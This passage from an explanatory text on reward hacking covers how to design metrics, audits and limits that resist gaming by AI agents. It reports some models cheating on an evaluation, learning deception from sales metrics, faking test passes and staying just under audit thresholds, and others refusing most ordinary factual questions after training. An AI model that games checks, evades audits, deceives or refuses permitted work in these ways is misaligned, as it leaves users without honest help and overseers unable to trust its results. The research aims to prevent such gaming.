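An AI wrote the patches that Neil rejected, but if he is right, a person was gaming the metric. The agent did what its user asked. Making the agent more obedient wouldn't help and might make the problem worse. By contrast, METR wanted an honest result from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the agent cheated by breaking the rules of the task to get a better score.

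Telling these cases apart requires knowing the agent's instructions as well as its output. Neil wondered whether the contributor had told Claude to look for any problems or only for spelling mistakes, but he could not tell from the pull requests. METR could judge much more easily because it had set up the evaluation and could read the model's written reasoning. Even so, it believes a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats, so careless instructions may lead to unwanted cheating.

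GPT-4o and the models in *Moloch's Bargain* could game their metrics without the models or their developers intending it. Training reinforced whatever scored well, including behaviour that the developers' own instructions or guidelines discouraged. The publishers on Facebook were closer to Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial case, because they worked out what the formula rewarded and supplied more of it.

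A seller who trains a model on sales and never checks its claims may profit from deception without intending to. Once someone has pointed out the false claims, a seller who leaves the training unchanged is choosing to let the deception continue. As El and Zou note, the harm usually falls on the public, and the organisation that uses the model may face consequences only if a court finds it liable.

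Model providers can refuse to take part, but so far they have done so unevenly. When El and Zou tried to repeat their experiment by training GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

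## Designing metrics that hold up under optimisation

A model provider can refuse to train on a bad metric, as OpenAI did with the election task, but most companies will look for a better metric instead, and they won't find a perfect one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that if an agent may choose any mix of behaviours, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, where it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does or where one of the two is constant. Designers can still make gaming harder, make it less rewarding, or limit how hard anyone optimises the metric.

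### Secrecy, randomness and choosing later

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes several ways to make a metric harder to predict. They mainly counter adversarial Goodhart, where people exploit a metric for their own ends.

The simplest defence against gaming is to keep the metric secret. A company could tell a vendor that it wants maintainable code without saying how it will measure that, so the vendor can't tune its agent to the measure. But secrecy becomes less effective over time, because every round of rewards gives people another chance to work out what earned them. Managers whose results depend on the scores also have a reason to leak the metric. Secrecy therefore works best for a metric that the company uses once and then replaces.

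With randomisation, the evaluator publishes the list of measures but sets their weights by chance. Suppose a trick adds 10 points to one of five measures, and the evaluator picks one measure at random to count after the work is done. The trick then gains 2 points on average. It would gain the same under a fixed score that weighted all five equally, so the randomness does not further deter an agent that cares only about its average reward. It does save the evaluator work, because she has to check only one of the five measures. Manheim warns that people may find the draw unfair and that random weights follow the real goal less closely than chosen ones.

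An evaluator can also set the weights after seeing the results, and throw out a measure that someone has obviously gamed. This slows feedback and leaves more room for favouritism. Manheim suggests leaving only part of the metric to be decided afterwards, by someone with no direct involvement.

### How much to reveal to a developer

Secrecy is also useful when the evaluator doesn't know everything worth testing. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) model an evaluator who wants a developer's AI to do well on every task that matters to society, weighted by importance. The evaluator knows only some of those tasks, and the developer may know others. The evaluator announces how it will score the AI, the developer trains the AI, and then the evaluator runs the test.

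If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no such test can guarantee the best outcome for society. They prove this by adding an important task that requires a quite different model, so the loss may be much smaller when tasks require overlapping skills.

Suppose the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private set. The developer's best response is to train for whatever it thinks might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator has never heard of. Society's loss is then at most

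$$4B \times \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi).$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible gap between two models' scores on any task, $\mu$ is the true importance of each task, and $\tilde\pi$ is the developer's estimate of how likely each task is to appear. TV is the total variation distance between $\mu$ and $\tilde\pi$, which is 0 when they match and 1 when they don't overlap. The loss can never exceed $B$, so this limit is informative only when the distance is below a quarter.

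A score based on one task is very noisy. Testing $k$ tasks per round cuts the variance to roughly $1/k$ of its size, but it also shows the developer more of what the evaluator tests. After $t$ rounds, with $N$ tasks in all, the limit on the loss is

$$4B \times \frac{kt}{kt + N}.$$

With 400 tasks and ten revealed each week, this stops being informative after about 13 weeks. Revealing two a week would extend that to more than a year, but would more than double the random error in each week's score.

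The remedy is to keep correcting the test's coverage, for example by adding tasks when users report failures it missed. Truong and colleagues simulated this with data from 48 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The loss peaked and then fell with correction, but kept growing without it.

The simulated developer behaved as the theory assumes, so the simulation doesn't show whether real developers would. The theory requires a developer that knows a lot about what matters and believes the evaluator does too. A developer that correctly guesses that the evaluator knows little will train for only a few of the things that matter. The model also treats every improvement on a task as genuine, so it doesn't cover agents that fake a pass.

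Private tests can also increase the effect of gaming. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated 13 benchmarks and replaced them all with private versions that weighted skills somewhat differently. The effect of gaming shrank on some benchmarks but consistently grew on three. It grew when the hidden weights favoured skills the developers were already strong in. For instance, a medical benchmark ended up rewarding general reasoning.

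### Adding metrics and pairing them

Using several metrics, which Manheim calls diversification, reduces noise and makes it harder to neglect whatever a single metric leaves out. The benefit is smaller when the metrics share errors. If two metrics each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error variance of their average is $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$. The table uses the earlier noisy metric, with a goal variance of 1 and an error variance of 4, and shows the predicted value of the goal when the score is 3 above average.

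| Errors of the added metric | Error variance of the average | Predicted goal |
|---|---|---|
| No added metric | 4 | 0.6 |
| Mostly the same ($\rho = 0.8$) | 3.6 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated ($\rho = 0$) | 2 | 1.0 |
| Mostly opposite ($\rho = -0.8$) | 0.4 | 2.1 |

The most useful metric to add is one that errs in the opposite direction from the original. To find one, a designer can ask how an agent could raise the original metric with the least effort, then add a measure that this trick would worsen. If the original metric is merged patches, the easiest trick is to flood the maintainer with trivial ones, so review time per useful patch is a good addition. Another test suite is a poor one, because trivial patches pass it too. Manheim gives an example from sales, where pushy tactics raise this month's figures but lead to fewer repeat customers later. Pairing metrics this way counters causal Goodhart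 as well as deliberate gaming, because an action that raises the first metric without serving the goal tends to worsen the second.

Pairing metrics with opposite errors isn't enough if neither measures what matters. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against one of two reward models, one favouring confident details and the other favouring displays of diligence. Before training, the language models invented details about non-existent studies, laws or towns in 83% to 95% of tests. Training on the first reward model raised this to between 97% and 100%. Training on the second cut it to between 17% and 30%, but those models also stopped answering 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions, mostly explaining how to look up the answer instead. Neither reward model checks facts, so averaging their scores still wouldn't reward the truth.

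Pairing also blocks only the exploits that somebody thought of. An agent will move on to the next easiest one, much as BenchJack found new exploits after each repair. And if the designer adds the two measures into one score, enough extra merges can offset any amount of wasted time.

### Limits instead of targets

A designer can prevent that trade by turning the system-level measure into a limit. The coding agent could be scored on its number of useful patches, provided that agents take no more than two of the maintainer's ten hours a week. At half an hour per patch, that allows four patches a week. In the original example, the agent's 20 patches cut the project's expected useful merges from 12 a week to 9. Four patches of the same quality would cut them only to 11. If the agent chose its patches more carefully and three of the four were useful, the project could expect 12.5.

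Limits suit system-level measures because these are often too noisy to reward directly. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, work out how heavily a benchmark should weight an item when developers respond to the score and dislike risk. For a single item, the best weight is

$$v = w \cdot \frac{x}{x + rs},$$

where $w$ is how much the item matters, $x$ how readily effort improves it, $s$ how noisy it is and $r$ how much the developer dislikes risk. If $w$ and $x$ are 1 and $rs$ is 4, the weight is only 0.2. A noisy but important measure would therefore have little influence as part of a score. As a limit, it has to detect only whether things have got clearly worse.

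Limits mainly counter extremal Goodhart. An agent gains nothing by pushing the measure far beyond the limit, so it has no reason to seek extreme values where the measure may no longer mean much. But it also has no reason to do better than the limit. Manheim cites Steven Shorrock's observation that limits on efficiency turn into targets. Airlines schedule crews as close as they can to the maximum duty hours, and crews may now be more overworked than before there was a maximum. The limit should therefore be set well short of the point where harm begins. It also has to cover all agents together, since ten agents allowed two hours each could ask for 20 hours from a maintainer who has ten.

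A pass mark works in a similar way. A commenter on the blog post *When to use quantilization* considers teachers whose pay depends on test scores. With a well-placed pass mark, only weak teachers need to teach to the test to pass. This relies on good teachers caring about what their pupils learn. An agent trained only to pass has no such motive, so it will use whichever method is easiest.

### Quantilisation

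Another approach is to make the agent optimise less hard. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation for this purpose while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. A quantiliser starts from a distribution $D$ of ordinary actions, such as the patches human contributors might send. It ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from the best fraction $q$. No action $a$ can then become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it ordinarily is:

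$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the ordinary level, or ten times for $q = 0.1$. This follows from multiplying each side by the harm each action does and summing over all actions.

Suppose one ordinary patch in 1,000 does damage that takes 100 hours to repair, an average of 0.1 hours per patch, and the metric rates these harmful patches highest. An agent that always picks the top-scoring patch causes 100 hours of repair work every time. A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ submits a harmful patch at most 1% of the time, so it causes at most one hour of repair work per patch on average. However, its average score is lower than that of the agent that always picks the top-scoring patch.

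This counters extremal Goodhart, but the cap applies to each action, not to the total. An agent that sends 100 times as many patches as a person could do 1,000 times as much damage in a week. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, also warns that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. If a harmful plan needs three steps and the agent quantilises each one separately, each step can become 10 times as likely and the whole plan $10^3 = 1{,}000$ times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the others.

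Keeping an optimiser close to ordinary behaviour does not help if that behaviour already includes the exploit. In a toy example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a tightly restricted optimiser still cut the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04 while raising the proxy to 0.87.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) finds that quantilization gives the best guarantee when the metric can overrate an action without limit but can underrate it only by a limited amount. If the overrating has a limit instead, either maximising the metric or plain imitation has a better guarantee. If neither error has a limit, only imitation has a guarantee.

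Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated games. In one, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward, but the proxy measured how far it leaned, so an agent trained to maximise the proxy leaned over and fell. Quantilisers beat the maximising agent in all three games. They clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, although the abstract says that they outperformed the baselines. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The experiments therefore support quantilising over maximising a bad proxy, but not over imitating people.

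### How large a penalty has to be

Audits lower the expected reward from gaming a metric. Suppose gaming earns an agent 10 points, which it keeps even if caught, and an auditor checks 5% of cases. With a penalty of $P$ points, gaming is worth $10 - 0.05P$ on average, so $P$ must exceed 200 to make gaming a net loss. In general, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the chance of getting caught.

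| Share of cases checked | Penalty must exceed | If the auditor misses half the gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 200 | 400 |
| 25% | 40 | 80 |

If the agent also forfeits the 10 points when caught, the threshold at 5% drops slightly, to 190.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) finds that audits determine whether an agent games a measure but not by how much, because in its main model faking more doesn't raise the chance of getting caught. This is a good reason to make the penalty grow with the size of the fake.

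The same arithmetic helps explain why random auditing failed in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model on programming problems where a faked pass earned 3.5 points if it went undetected and −2.5 if an auditor caught it, while an honest failure earned 0.5. With a third of passes audited at random, a fake was worth about $3.5 - 0.33 \times 6 = 1.5$ points on average, still more than an honest failure. Late in training, 36% to 56% of the model's attempts were fakes. Training reinforces a fake most strongly on problems where few attempts have passed, and auditing those problems first brought faking close to zero with about half as many checks.

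On a second task, Li and colleagues raised the penalty to make up for the cases that random audits missed. Faking fell, but the models were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than with the better-chosen audits, partly because rare, huge penalties made training erratic. Wang and colleagues also found that rare penalties worked less well. With the expected penalty held constant, auditing 20% of answers instead of 2% raised the trained models' win rate, as judged by other models, by about 4 percentage points, while rare audits with severe penalties were barely better than no audits.

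In one study, random audits were as efficient per audit as ones that targeted suspicious answers. The targeted audits, unlike the random ones, had a threshold that triggered a check, and slightly more answers than expected fell just below it. This is an early sign that models learn to stay under the threshold.

Large penalties also hurt honest agents who are wrongly accused. An auditor might check 5% of cases and wrongly accuse 2% of the honest ones she checks. With a 200-point penalty, honest agents would lose only 0.2 points on average, but those wrongly accused would lose 200. Checking more often allows a smaller penalty but takes more of the auditor's time.

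### Who should measure, and how openly

No single party sees all of a coding agent's effects, and most have a stake in the result. The developer can read the agent's trajectories. The company that uses it knows what it costs and can test its own programmers' skills. A project maintainer knows how much time she lost, and GitHub can compare thousands of projects. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that firms have an incentive to steer benchmarks towards what their own products do well, and that the incentive grows as market access, regulation or reputation comes to depend on the scores. A maintainer who dislikes AI patches could likewise overstate her review time. So the people who bear an effect should report it, and somebody without a stake should check a sample of the reports.

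The choice of whose interests count also affects what looks worth measuring. Haupt and colleagues rated benchmark questions by whether they related to work that 1,500 workers wanted AI to automate or help with. Few questions did, and the maths benchmarks did badly. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that this rating leaves out consumers and students, who might value maths more, as well as safety effects on others.

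Secrecy makes any evaluator's work harder to check. Truong and colleagues accept that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability, and a vendor can't dispute a secret score that lost it a contract. But an evaluator could publish the goal, the kinds of evidence, the sampling rule and the penalties, and hide only the individual test cases until the test is over. If she also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of those cases beforehand, anyone can later confirm that she didn't swap them. Releasing used cases helps developers to specialise, so she'll need a steady supply of new ones.

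Random audits need even less secrecy. Everyone can know that a maintainer will reread 5% of patches, as long as nobody knows which ones.

### A scorecard for the coding agent

The company whose agent sends patches to an open-source project could combine these designs. In the table below, the first measure is a score to raise and the others are limits.

| Measure | Who measures | Baseline | Likely exploit | Check |
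|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's useful patches | Maintainer | Share of human patches that are useful | Sending many trivial fixes | Review-time limit; a second maintainer rereads a random sample |
| Project's useful merges per week: no clear fall | Project | Random weeks without the agent, and the months before it arrived | Making colleagues depend on the agent | Compare the two baselines: output in weeks without the agent shouldn't drop below its earlier level |
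| Review time on all agents' patches: at most two hours a week | Maintainer | No agents | Patches that look safe to approve unread | Track the share approved without comment |
| Faults within 90 days: no more than the baseline | Project | Human patches of similar size | Repairing its own faults inside unrelated patches | Trace a sample of repairs back to the patch at fault |
| Broken project rules: none | Company | The project's written rules | Leaving actions out of its report | Keep logs that the agent can't edit |
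| Programmers' unaided debugging: no loss | Company | Similar programmers without the agent | Practising for the test | Use new problems, including the agent's own faulty code |
| Planted faults that every AI reviewer misses: no more than the baseline | Outside evaluator | Faults that an equal number of human reviewers all miss | Tuning the reviewers to known faults | Plant new kinds of fault each time |

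The skill test and the comparison with weeks when the agent is off will take months to show much. Until then, the company depends mostly on review time and the random rereading.

The share of patches reread has to depend on how many the agent produces. If it produces four a week, a 5% audit would reach one patch every five weeks. Rereading one patch a week would take about half an hour and raise the rate to 25%, so the penalty for a trick worth 10 points would have to exceed 40 points instead of 200.
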